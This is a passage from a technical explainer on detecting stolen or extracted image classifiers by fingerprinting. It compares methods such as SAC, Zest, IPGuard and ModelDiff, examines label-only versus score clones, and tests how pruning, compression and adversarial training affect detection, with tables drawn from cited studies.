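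SAC has the temperature problem too. If the thief had run the stolen model unaltered but at temperature 2, the three similarities would be 0.99, 0.69 and 0.70, and the distance would be 0.18. Flatter scores make all images look more alike. Guan and colleagues didn't test rescaling as an attack. When the two models have the same classes, a tester can correct for it by adjusting the suspect's temperature until its average top score equals the source model's.

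When the suspect returns only labels, Guan and colleagues build substitute scores from them:

(1 − ε) × (1 for the predicted class, 0 for the others) + ε / C

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, a smoothed label assigns 0.91 to the predicted class and 0.01 to each of the others. This makes the formulas work but can't recover the confidence scores the service left out. Two images have a similarity of 1 if their labels match and 0.02 if they don't, so the similarity table only records which images the suspect puts in the same class.

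### How well SAC works

Guan and colleagues report these AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Type of clone | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC, misclassified photos | SAC, spliced photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned leaked copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score clones | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label-only clones | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label-only clones, then trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
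| Leaked copies retrained for new classes | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

IPGuard and conferrable examples drop to about chance in the fourth row because both depend on the kind of image that the thief has trained the clone to resist. Neither method can be applied in the last row because the wrong label it tests for no longer exists.

SAC also takes little time to prepare. Making the spliced photos took 4.45 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for the version that needs practice clones and seven hours for conferrable examples. The splicing seems to matter, because the AUC for label-only clones fell from 1.00 to 0.88 when Guan and colleagues used 100 ordinary photos instead.

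When SAC used smoothed labels instead of scores, its AUC stayed at 1.0 for all the fine-tuned, pruned and extracted clones. It was 0.9 for leaked copies whose last layer the thief had retrained for new classes. When the thief had retrained every layer, it was 0.0, which means that every independent model looked more like the source than any of the stolen ones did. A thief would use these fully retrained copies, because they reached 77.9% accuracy on the new classes, against 34.0% for the copies with only a new last layer. SAC without scores is therefore unreliable for detecting a stolen model that someone has retrained for another task.

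The perfect results should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. Guan and colleagues trained five models for each combination of attack and network design, and they used a single design for the test with new classes, so that row is based on only a few models. Godinot and colleagues also found that the clones and independent models built for these experiments differed unusually widely on photos the source model gets wrong, which suits SAC particularly well.

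In their own comparison, which added a second collection of models, SAC was still the best of the six methods on extracted clones. But its use of scores and a table of similarities helped little on score clones, where it caught only 3 percentage points more than matching labels on misclassified photos did. On ordinary label-only clones, it caught 13 points more. For a suspect with the same classes as the source model, it is reasonable to match labels first and use SAC as a second check.

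### Face recognition

Some services return neither scores nor class labels. A face verification service, for example, takes two photos and reports only whether they show the same person. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (Guan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapts SAC to this case by turning the yes-or-no answers into something like a list of scores.

For each test photo, the tester collects 50 other photos of the same person. The tester saves the test photo as a heavily compressed JPEG, pairs it with each of the 50, and runs each pair through the suspect model, which classifies the faces as matching or not. The 50 results, recorded as 1 for a match and 0 for no match, replace the scores in step 2. The rest of SAC is unchanged.

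The compression is necessary because a good verification model outputs 1, meaning yes, for nearly every clear pair, and a list of 50 ones doesn't show where the model came from. Compressing the photos flips some of the answers, and a clone's answers tend to flip on the same pairs as its source's. For copies made by distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the source model, the AUC was 0.56 with clean photos and 0.92 with compressed ones. These copies were made with access to the source model's internals, so the 0.92 may not hold for clones made through a public service.

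The average AUC over five kinds of clone was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a version of IPGuard adapted to faces and 0.79 for conferrable examples. The drawback is that each test photo takes 50 queries, so a table for 50 photos would take 2,500.

Guan and colleagues also tested SAC with compressed photos on a classifier that recognises emotions in faces, where the suspect returns ordinary scores. SAC averaged 0.97, and 0.92 on label-only clones. They chose JPEG compression because it had the highest average AUC of the 14 ways of degrading an image they tried, so some of its lead over the other 13 may be luck. It also has a practical advantage, because people often upload compressed photos.

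### Comparing explanations

Two models can give a photo the same scores for different reasons. One might recognise a lighthouse by its tower and the other by the sea around it. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents Zest, a method that finds these reasons with an existing technique called LIME and then compares them.

LIME makes many versions of a photo, each with some segments missing. It fills the gaps with something neutral, such as plain grey or a blur, and records the model's scores for each version (Ademi and Noppel, 2026). It then fits a simple formula that predicts a score by adding up one weight for each visible segment. If hiding the tower sharply lowers the "lighthouse" score, the tower gets a large weight.

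*A Zest of LIME* proposes fitting a formula that approximates each model's outputs for each reference photo. The tester then joins the weights from each model's formulas into one list and calculates the cosine distance between the two lists. This works even if the networks have different designs, because the weights belong to the formulas and not to the networks.

The instructions for *Zest-Model-Distance*, the code for the method, recommend dividing this distance by the average distance between at least five pairs of independently trained models with the same designs and data as the two in question, and treating a result below 1 as a sign that the models are related. That threshold is far too lenient for an accusation, because roughly half of all unrelated pairs will also fall below the average for unrelated pairs.

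Godinot and colleagues limited Zest to 100 queries, a tenth of its usual minimum. With that limit, it detected fewer extracted clones than comparing the two models' labels on misclassified photos did.

### Images made to produce a chosen score

The owner of the source model can also choose a score in advance and alter a photo so that the model produces it. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for a chosen class other than the model's top prediction. For example, the owner might alter a lighthouse photo so that "candle" scores 0.30 while "lighthouse" stays in first place.

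The owner uses the source model's weights to work out how each pixel affects the two classes, then changes the pixels in many small steps that raise both scores at the expense of all the others. Along the way, the owner adjusts the balance between the two classes until "candle" settles within 0.5% of its target. The owner then sends the image to the suspect and calculates the relative error:

|target score − suspect's score| / target score

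If the suspect gives "candle" 0.29, the error is about 0.03. If it gives 0.003, the error is 0.99.

Sano and colleagues tested this on ImageNet networks with 100 photos for each source model and targets between 0.10 and 0.40. The average error was close to 0 when the suspect was the source model itself and close to 1 for every other network, including a later version of the same ResNet50. The changes to the photos were practically invisible, and the answers don't look odd to the suspect's operator because the correct class still gets the highest score.

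The method is most useful for demonstrating copying to a third party. For example, a court's expert could pick the photo, the class and the score, and the owner would have to produce an image that makes the suspect return that score for that class. This would be very hard for someone without the weights, and the owner never has to hand over the source model.

The clean split in this experiment is less informative than it looks. An identical copy always returns the same score as the source model, so an error near 0 was certain, and comparing scores on a few ordinary photos would also have exposed the copy. Sano and colleagues expect the images to work on slightly altered copies, but they left pruned and retrained models for later work and did not test extracted clones. If the operator of a stolen model changed the temperature, the score would also move off its target, even with the weights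 unchanged.

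## How clones of labels differ from clones of confidence scores

It helps an owner who suspects extraction to know whether the copier trained on labels or confidence scores. Label-only clones are harder to detect than score clones, so a negative result is weaker evidence against copying if the copier had only labels. Knowing what the copier trained on may also help show how the model was copied. If the owner's service has only ever returned labels, nobody could have trained a score clone on its answers, so a suspect that reproduces the source model's scores in detail more likely comes from stolen weights.

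### The two training losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*, which measures how far the network's answers are from the ones it should give. For label-only clones, Guan and colleagues use a standard loss called cross-entropy:

label loss = −ln q_y

Here y is the class the source model ranked first, and q_y is the clone's score for that class. The clone's scores for the other classes don't appear in the formula.

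For score clones, they add a second term:

score loss = α × KL(source's softened scores, clone's softened scores) + (1 − α) × label loss

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the scores count compared with the label. "Softened" means the copier first evens out both sets of scores by raising the temperature.

The next table applies both losses to the elephant photo, with ResNet50 as the source model and two invented clones. It leaves out the softening and the other 997 classes to keep the arithmetic simple.

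| | Indian elephant | Tusker | African elephant | Label loss | Divergence from ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.827 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Clone A | 0.900 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Clone B | 0.900 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.056 |

Clone B has the runners-up in the wrong order. Its label loss is the same as clone A's, but its divergence is more than twice as high. A perfect replica of ResNet50 would have the highest label loss of the three, because it would be the least sure of "Indian elephant". Training on labels therefore tends to make a clone more confident than its source.

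The temperature determines how much the losing classes matter. Guan and colleagues set it to 20, which turns ResNet50's three scores into 0.359, 0.325 and 0.315. If all 1,000 classes were included, the losing ones would together hold almost all of the total. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that at very high temperatures the loss gives every class equal importance, however unlikely. At a moderate temperature such as 4, a small network can concentrate on the few highest-ranked classes.

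A copier can do the softening from the published scores alone, without the source model's weights. This works less well if the service rounds its scores or returns only the top few, because the copier then knows little about the lowest-scoring classes.

### What each clone should inherit

A copier learns from a label which class scored highest, but not by how much or which class came second. The clone still ranks the other classes, but it learns that ranking from the photos and from the labels of other photos, much as an independent model does.

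The difference is largest for photos that don't fit any class well. Orekondy and colleagues sent unrelated photos to their 256-class source model. For one photo, the model's top answers were Homer Simpson (0.41), backpack (0.09) and gas pump (0.09). A copier who received only the label would train the clone to answer "Homer Simpson" with full confidence. With the scores, the copier could train it to reproduce the source model's lower confidence and its scores for the other classes.

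The losses suggest these differences:

| Trait | Label-only clone | Score clone |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | Matches the source model more often than an independent model does | Matches somewhat more often still |
| Particular mistakes | Repeats some, mostly those the source model makes on many similar photos | Repeats more |
| Order of the runners-up | Hardly closer to the source model's than an independent model's order is | Clearly closer |
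| Level of confidence | Depends on the clone's own training, and is often too high | Close to the source model's |

The last row is the least useful to a tester, because changing the temperature alters the confidence but not the order of the runner-up classes.

### How closely students match their teachers

Engineers have made score clones of their own models for years, usually to get a smaller and faster network. In this practice, called *knowledge distillation*, the original network is the teacher and the new one is the student. Stanton and colleagues tested the common assumption that a student ends up behaving much like its teacher.

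They distinguish a student's accuracy from its *fidelity*, which is how closely its answers match the teacher's. One of their measures of fidelity is raw agreement on the test images. In their main experiments, they trained the students on the teachers' scores alone, to keep the true labels from influencing the result.

On the easy task of recognizing handwritten digits, a student gave the same label as its teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 examples. The student had the same design and was trained on the teacher's scores for tens of thousands of images or more.

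On CIFAR-100, the students did much worse. A ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher, five ResNet-56 networks acting together, on 84.5% of test images. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images, but the best, blending pairs of images, raised agreement only to about 86%. Enlarging the student hardly helped, and networks of another design gave similar results.

As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained other students in the same way but from a different teacher. Many of these agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did. Most of the agreement arose because both networks were good at the task. Even a clone trained on confidence scores may therefore stand out only slightly if the tester compares top labels on ordinary photos.

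The students' main difficulty was in training. A ResNet-20 student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 79% of the *training* images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given the student a perfect match, but training didn't find them.

Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, the students reached a different solution from the teacher's. With 37.5%, they ended close to the teacher and agreed with it nearly 100% of the time. This helps explain why leaked copies resemble their source so much more than extracted clones do. A leaked copy starts at the source model's solution, while a clone trained only on the source's answers usually starts somewhere else.

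Starting a student from the teacher's initial random weights did not make it agree with the teacher more often. Students that started from those weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, and students that started from other weights agreed on 77.2%.

In another experiment, the teachers were trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training set. Students trained on the other half were less accurate than students trained on the teachers' images, but they matched their teachers more closely. A copier seldom has the source model's training images, but lacking them apparently doesn't reduce fidelity.

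Stanton and colleagues concluded that a more faithful student isn't always more accurate. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, partly revised this conclusion by varying the number of images used to train the student. They compared each student with a network of the same design trained on the true labels of the same images. No student agreed fully with its teacher, but the more a student's agreement with the teacher exceeded that network's, the more accuracy the student had usually gained from the teacher.

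They also tested whether the students benefited from what the teacher's scores contained or just from having softer targets. For this they used smoothed labels, which give every losing class the same small score. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Share of the training images used | True labels | Smoothed true labels | Teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
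| 40% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Smoothing added less than a percentage point at every size, while the teacher's scores added up to 25 points. A student can therefore learn a lot from how a teacher divides its score among the losing classes. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the teacher's scores with its top label, the students lost part of the gain, and the loss was largest when they had few images.

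This only indirectly supports the prediction that score clones learn from the runner-up classes. The experiments measured accuracy and top labels, but not how often a student and its teacher rank the same class second.

### Copies of less cooperative models

In distillation, the teacher's owner wants the student to succeed, but a copier has to work with whatever the source model's service returns. In *Knockoff Nets*, the copy lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the copier had only labels.

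Accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity, however. When Orekondy and colleagues trained a copy of the 256-class model on that model's scores for its own training images, the copy was right on 82.6% of test photos and the source model on 78.8%. The two must have given different labels on at least 3.8% of the photos, because the copy was right on that many more.

The loss from having only labels can be much smaller when the copier has many suitable pictures. Guan and colleagues gave the copier half of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 25,000 pictures. Their label-only clones were between 0.6 and 2.9 percentage points less accurate than score clones of the same network design.

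Research on watermarks, which are in effect mistakes that the owner plants on purpose, gives more direct evidence about inherited mistakes. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted several kinds of watermark and then extracted each model twice, once from its scores and once from its labels. With an earlier watermark, MEA-Defender, a CIFAR-10 score clone repeated 92% of the planted mistakes and a label-only clone repeated 36%. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 91% and 26%. Their own watermark is designed to survive extraction, but on CIFAR-10 the figure still fell from 99% for the score clone to 75% for the label-only clone.

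A clone trained only on labels is probably somewhat more likely to inherit the source model's natural mistakes than the ones MEA-Defender plants as a watermark. The watermark uses artificial images that a copier is unlikely to send to the source model. But if the source model mistakes some lighthouses for candles in ordinary photos, a copier who sends those photos will train the clone on the wrong labels.

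### Detection rates for the two kinds of clone

Godinot and colleagues tested fingerprinting methods on both kinds of clone, using two published collections of models. SACBench, from Guan and colleagues, contains CIFAR-10 classifiers in four network designs. ModelReuse, from the makers of ModelDiff, contains models that recognise 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog. Each source model has its own set of clones and unrelated models. Godinot and colleagues calculated a detection rate for each source model, averaged the rates, and repeated every test five times.

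With 100 queries and 5% false alarms, the methods detected these shares of clones:

| Method | Score clones | Label-only clones | Label-only clones trained to resist adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Anna Karenina heuristic | 78% | 46% | 92% |
| ZestOfLIME | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| IPGuard | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| Random photos | 46% | 7% | 6% |

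Every method caught fewer ordinary label-only clones than score clones. The detection rate was 22 percentage points lower for SAC and 52 points lower for IPGuard. Testing with misclassified photos, as the Anna Karenina heuristic does, caught label-only clones exactly as often as testing with random photos caught score clones, so the better choice of images roughly made up for label-only clones' weaker resemblance to the original.

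Much of the difference between methods probably comes from the kind of image each one uses. When the source model misclassifies a photo, the wrong label alone is enough to pass the mistake on to the clone. IPGuard's images lie near the source model's decision boundary, and a copier can learn little from labels about exactly where that boundary is. Suppose one photo gets 0.51 for "lighthouse" and 0.49 for "candle", and another gets 0.99 and 0.01. A copier who sees the scores can tell that the first photo is almost on the boundary. A copier who sees only labels knows that both photos are on the "lighthouse" side, so the clone's boundary could fall anywhere between them and the nearest photo labeled "candle".

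This can't be the whole explanation, because on Guan and colleagues' own models, IPGuard had the same AUC for both kinds of clone. This was true on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of small ImageNet pictures, where both AUCs were 0.97. The choice of measure may explain part of the discrepancy. An AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all independent models as clones, so two groups of clones can have the same AUC but very different detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

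The amount of training data may matter too. The standard training set for the flower task has only 1,020 photos, or ten for each kind of flower, while the CIFAR-10 copiers had 2,500 for each class. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that training on labels alone hurts student models most when images are scarce. If the builders of the flower clones had few photos, their label-only clones would resemble the source model much less than their score clones did.

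In SACBench, SAC's results differed between the two kinds of clone only when it used easy images. Replacing the spliced photos with ordinary ones lowered its AUC for label-only clones but left its AUC for score clones at 1.00.

SAC and the Anna Karenina heuristic caught more of the clones whose makers had tried to avoid detection (last column of the table) than of the ordinary label-only clones. This doesn't mean that resistance training makes a clone easier to find, because only SACBench includes resistant clones, and SACBench is the easier collection for these two methods. The heuristic's 46% rate on ordinary label-only clones is an average over SACBench and the flower and dog clones. If it caught a similar share of SACBench's resistant clones and ordinary label-only clones, its rate on the flower and dog clones must have been below 46%.

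### Are the test models realistic?

Godinot and colleagues argue that these collections are too easy to show which methods are best. Their simple heuristic did about as well as the best published methods on SACBench and the dog models, and better than all of them on the flower models. Nearly every method easily detected most of the leaked copies, so a method's overall average is a poor measure of how well it detects extraction.

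To find out why, they calculated how often the two models in each pair disagreed on photos the source model got wrong, which is one minus the match rate on errors. In SACBench, the rates for clones and unrelated models were clearly separated and varied little from pair to pair. In ModelReuse, the rates varied much more, and the two groups overlapped considerably. Godinot and colleagues think the way Guan and colleagues built SACBench may have produced too little variety, which would make fingerprinting methods look better than they are.

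Real clones may also be harder to detect than those in SACBench, where copiers had pictures from the same collection as the source model's training data. Orekondy and colleagues showed that a copier can clone a model using unrelated photos, and a clone trained that way may share fewer of the source model's mistakes on ordinary photos. An owner therefore shouldn't count on the 59% detection rate for label-only clones.

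The table also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scores. In SACBench, the loss for score clones also includes the source model's label, so the table compares labels alone with labels and scores together. This is fair in practice, because a copier who has the scores always has the label too.

### When the suspect's weights are public

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, developed a test for whether a model with published weights is a student of a particular teacher. The test needs the student's weights but only query access to the teacher, whereas the teacher's owner usually has the teacher's weights and only query access to the suspected student.

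The method assumes that nobody has kept the training images, so it has to make its own:

1. Train an image generator to produce pictures that the student classifies with high confidence. The pictures must also produce the same average activity inside the network as real training images did. Many networks store those averages with their weights, which is why the method needs the weights.
2. Send the pictures to the student and to each possible teacher.
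3. For each picture and each teacher, calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's scores and the teacher's, and take 1 divided by it. Average the results over all the pictures.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Shi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with four possible teachers and on ImageNet with three. For comparison, they also replaced the generated pictures with real ones from the training data. The table shows how often each version chose the right teacher. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet.

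| Number of images | CIFAR-10, generated | CIFAR-10, real | ImageNet, generated | ImageNet, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% | 47% | 56% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% | 66% | 77% |
| 100 | 87% | 95% | 75% | 91% |

The version with real images is more interesting for an owner because it needs only training images, which the owner has, and the suspect's full scores, not the student's weights. With 100 images, this simple comparison of scores was right more than 90% of the time.

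The test always picks the closest candidate as the teacher, even if the suspect is an independent model, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate. Shi and colleagues tried a yes-or-no version only on text-to-image models. With 50 inputs, it was right on 86% of 30 pairs.

They also found that copying may not be detectable unless the student relies heavily on the teacher's scores. They trained students on mixtures of the true labels and the teacher's scores in varying proportions. When the scores had less than half of the weight in the loss, a student's outputs could be as far from its teacher's as from those of an independent model with the student's design. A copier with many correctly labelled photos could therefore supplement them with the source model's scores and leave little trace of having done so.

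### Inferring which kind of clone it is

When a suspect returns scores, the tester can compare its resemblance to the source model in top labels with its resemblance in the runners-up. Both kinds of clone should repeat unusually many of the source model's mistakes, but only a score clone should also rank the losing classes in an unusually similar order. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Choose two sets of photos. The first consists of the source model's mistakes. The second consists of photos for which its top score is moderate, say between 0.5 and 0.9, so that the runners-up have scores worth comparing.
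2. Calculate the match rate on errors for the first set.
3. In the second set, keep only the photos to which both models give the same top label. Calculate how often they also agree on the class in second place. Leaving out the other photos prevents a difference in top labels from affecting the result.
4. Measure a group of independent models in the same way. For each of the two measures, subtract their average from the suspect's result and divide by their standard deviation. This gives the suspect's *excess agreement*.
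5. Train several practice clones of each kind, measure them too, and see which group the suspect resembles.

Suppose the independent models have an average match rate on errors of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and agree with the source model on the runner-up 55% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Four invented suspects might then look like this:

| Match rate on errors | Excess | Same runner-up | Excess | Likely origin |
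|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 58% | 0.6 | Label-only clone |
| 65% | 4.5 | 80% | 5.0 | Score clone |
| 98% | 7.8 | 97% | 8.4 | Leaked copy |
| 25% | 0.5 | 53% | −0.4 | Independent model, or a clone too faint to detect |

The first two suspects look almost equally suspicious from their labels alone, but they differ by 22 points on the second-place class. For more sensitivity, the tester can correlate the two models' log-scores for the source model's top few losing classes, which uses more of the available information than second place alone.

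A score clone could look like a label-only clone for several reasons. The copier may have given the scores little weight, as in the mixtures that Shi and colleagues tested, or may have received only the top one or two scores. The operator may have adjusted the scores separately for each class, which can change the order of the classes below the top one unless the tester corrects for it. The source model's service may also have rounded or altered its scores before the copier saw them. The owner should therefore compare the suspect's outputs with both the source model's exact scores and, if records exist, the answers the service gave at the time.

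A clone made from labels alone could be mistaken for one made from confidence scores. The copier could send many slightly altered versions of each photo and train on how often each label comes back. If 70 of 100 versions come back as "lighthouse" and 30 as "candle", those proportions are a rough substitute for the missing scores. This takes many more queries, which the owner may be able to find in the service's logs.

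The suspect and the source model may also rank the losing classes alike if both started from the same public network, even though neither learned from the other's scores. The independent models in step 4 should include some that started from that network. Otherwise the tester could mistake a label-only clone for a score clone.

A leaked copy is easy to recognise if its weights are unaltered, because it matches the original on nearly everything. As a thief changes the weights further, both kinds of agreement fall, and the copy may agree with the original only about as much as a score clone does. Access records may then help more than the outputs. If the service never returned scores, a high excess of agreement on the runners-up suggests that the copier either took the weights or patiently estimated the scores from labels.

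The procedure follows from the training losses and fits the detection results, but those results don't validate it. Godinot and colleagues, like Guan and colleagues, tested whether a method could tell clones from unrelated models, not whether it could tell clones of labels from clones of confidence scores. A tester should therefore first try the procedure on practice clones that weren't used to set it up, preferably with several network designs and different training images. Even if it sorted 20 such clones without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

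## How far the evidence survives changes to the clone

Few companies run a classifier exactly as it came out of training. They may store its weights in a smaller format, train it further on their customers' photos, or compress incoming images. A thief can make the same changes to disguise a stolen model, and a tester can rarely tell the motive from the outputs. But each kind of change affects labels and scores differently, so the tester can often work out which changes someone made.

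Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection*, measured how far some of these changes move the scores. They picked the 1,000 training photos on which the source model was least certain and took the logarithm of every score. For each class, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the two models' lists of log-scores, then averaged these distances over the classes. An unaltered copy would have a distance of zero.

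| Suspect | Average distance from source model |
|---|---|
| Copy with 16-bit weights | 0.1 |
| Copy with 8-bit weights | 1.1 |
| Copy with last layer trained further | 3.5 |
| Copy with 30% of weights pruned, then trained further | 21.6 |
| Copy with last layer reset and retrained | 21.9 |
| Copy with 60% of weights pruned, then trained further | 25.9 |
| Copy with all layers trained further | 29.6 |
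| Copy with last layer reset and all layers retrained | 38.3 |
| Independent model | 69.0 |

Their detector combines this distance with a similar one based on cosines. It flagged 95 of the 96 altered copies included in these averages and none of 60 independent models.

### Lower precision, pruning and further training

Lowering the precision of the clone's weights rounds each one slightly, which barely changes the scores. A tester should therefore see the clone and the source model give the same label to almost every photo, with the few exceptions where the source model's top two scores are close. The elephant photo would keep its label because its top class scores far above the next.

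A pruned copy keeps many of the source model's mistakes but adds new ones, so its accuracy drops while its match rate on errors can stay high. Further training on correctly labeled photos should correct some of the mistakes the copy shares with the source model, so the match rate falls even though accuracy may rise.

Godinot and colleagues tested all three changes on leaked copies, along with transfer, in which someone retrains the copy on a new set of pictures. These are the detection rates with 100 queries and 5% false alarms:

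| Method | Lower precision | Further training | Transfer | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Anna Karenina heuristic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ZestOfLIME | 100% | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| Random photos | 93% | 100% | 48% | 71% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because they cover different models. The lower-precision copies were all flower and dog classifiers, while the further-trained and transferred copies were all CIFAR-10 models, which are easier to detect. Only the pruned copies came from both collections, which may be part of why they look hardest to detect.

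Luan and colleagues ran four detectors on the flower and dog classifiers, and three of them missed more copies when more of the weights were pruned. With 20% pruned, IPGuard found 10 of 12 copies and the other three detectors found all 12. With 80% pruned, IPGuard found 2, Luan and colleagues' own method found 6, and ModelDiff found 9. Only DeepJudge, which compares scores on adversarial examples, still found all 12.

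Two changes together can also weaken the evidence more than either does alone. In a test on pet-photo classifiers in *UniReFP*, the Anna Karenina heuristic had an AUC of 1.00 both for copies that were only pruned and for copies that were only trained further. The AUC fell to 0.87 when the copier pruned 70% of the weights and then trained the model further.

### Changes to the incoming image

An operator can process each picture before it reaches the model, without changing the weights. Many services compress images anyway, and some adjust the contrast or reduce the number of colours. The model then classifies a slightly different picture from the one the tester sent. Clear photos keep their labels, but harder ones may not, and the scores change by a different amount on every image. This makes preprocessing harder to undo than a new temperature, which changes the scores for every image by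 the same rule.

A more drastic option is to average over noise, a technique called *randomized smoothing*. The operator makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and combines the results into one answer. The usual purpose is to protect a model against adversarial examples. Maho and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image and found this the hardest change to see through. Their detection rates, with 100 queries and labels only, were:

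| Change to the leaked copy | IPGuard | Random photos | 30/70 mix | Photos with highest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last layer pruned | 100% | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Filters pruned | 89% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| All layers pruned | 73% | 70% | 90% | 94% |
| Last layer trained further | 92% | 91% | 97% | 97% |
| All layers trained further | 0.5% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
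| JPEG compression of images | 100% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Contrast equalized | 27% | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| Fewer colours | 9% | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Averaging over noise | 26% | 49% | 79% | 86% |

Maho and colleagues attribute IPGuard's low rate under noise to the averaging, which they say crumples the decision boundary, where IPGuard's images lie. Suppose IPGuard has altered a lighthouse photo until the source model only just labels it "candle". Of the 100 noisy copies, 40 might still be labelled "candle" and 60 "lighthouse", so the service returns "lighthouse" and the match is lost. If the source model instead labels an unaltered lighthouse photo "candle" with high confidence, perhaps 90 of the noisy copies will get the same label, and the service will still return "candle".

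Noise also weakens the evidence from ordinary photos, though less. The few hard photos in a random sample are the most useful for identifying a clone, but their predicted labels are also the most likely to change under noise. This probably explains why tests using random photos detected only 49% of the smoothed copies.

IPGuard detected every copy that used JPEG compression. This is puzzling because engineers recommend JPEG compression as a defence against adversarial examples, since it discards fine detail. IPGuard missed nearly all the copies with all layers trained further, but this may be due to the faster search that Maho and colleagues used to make its images, since Luan and colleagues used IPGuard to detect all 12 of their copies of this kind. IPGuard's failures in this table are therefore weaker evidence than the results for ordinary photos.

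A tester can check for these changes. If the noise changes with each query, a borderline photo sent repeatedly will get different labels, whereas an ordinary classifier would give it the same label every time. If the tester suspects that a service reduces the colours, they can run the source model on colour-reduced versions of the test photos. A clone's answers should match those results better than they match the source model's answers to the original photos.

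Maho and colleagues detected 96.9% of altered copies when they knew the kind of change and compared the suspect with a typical copy altered in that way. When they didn't know the kind of change, they compared the suspect with the unaltered original and detected 91.1%. Choosing the wrong altered copy for the comparison can make detection much worse. The rate fell to 28.4% when they compared every suspect with the most heavily altered known copy of the same source, whatever the kind of change.

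### Coarser or missing scores

Rounding scores, shortening the list or returning only a label doesn't change the top label, so the match rate on errors and the label-only detection rates in the last table stay the same. However, the tester loses the evidence from the lower-ranked labels.

The smallest scores can matter a great deal for detecting extracted clones. Luan and colleagues repeated their test without taking logarithms, so that small scores hardly counted. They found 113 of 126 clones, down from 122, and false alarms rose from 0 to 4 out of 60. Of the 9 clones extracted with Knockoff Nets, they found 4, down from 8. Rounding scores to two decimals would have a similar effect, because it turns most small scores into zeros.

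Some services also add small random changes to their scores to make extraction harder. These changes partly cancel out over many images if they are independent from one image to the next. The tester can still rely on labels if the service doesn't change the top class.

### Clones trained to resist altered images

*Adversarial training* makes a classifier harder to fool by also training it on versions of each picture altered to mislead it, with the same label as the original. Many companies have good reason to do this, for example if people might try to trick their content filter. Adversarial training also defeats any fingerprint made of such altered pictures, as Guan and colleagues pointed out when they proposed SAC.

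In Godinot and colleagues' tests on label-only clones trained in this way, SAC detected 100% of the clones, the Anna Karenina heuristic 92%, and IPGuard only 2%.

In the lighthouse example, the clone has learned to ignore small changes like the ones that pushed IPGuard's photo over the boundary to "candle", so it still labels the photo "lighthouse". IPGuard flagged only 2% of these clones, compared with 5% of independent models, so the clones apparently matched the source model on the altered images less often than many independent models did.

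A natural mistake is a wrong answer on an unaltered image. Adversarial training reinforces whatever labels the copier supplies, including the wrong ones. If the source model's answers taught the clone to label an ordinary lighthouse photo "candle", adversarial training teaches it to also answer "candle" for slightly altered versions of the photo. The clone won't have seen the tester's own photos, but it may well repeat the source model's mistakes on those that resemble its training photos.

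Conferrable examples fail for the same reason. When Lukas and colleagues limited the pixel changes to 2.5% of the full range, adversarially trained clones gave the expected wrong label for only 15% of the images, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

### New classes and new kinds of output

A leaked copy can also be retrained for a different task. If someone retrains an animal classifier to recognise flowers, for example, the two models have no shared labels to compare. When Luan and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks for three other sets of classes, IPGuard and DeepJudge detected none of the 12 copies. Godinot and colleagues found 100% detection rates after transfer, but their test doesn't cover a change of task well. They describe the thief as using a leaked model for the same task, so the copies' classes probably still matched the source model's.

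ModelDiff gets around the problem by never comparing one model's output with the other's. Li and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Take a set of ordinary photos and make an adversarial version of each, using the source model. The altered versions should change the source model's output as much as possible, and in different ways.
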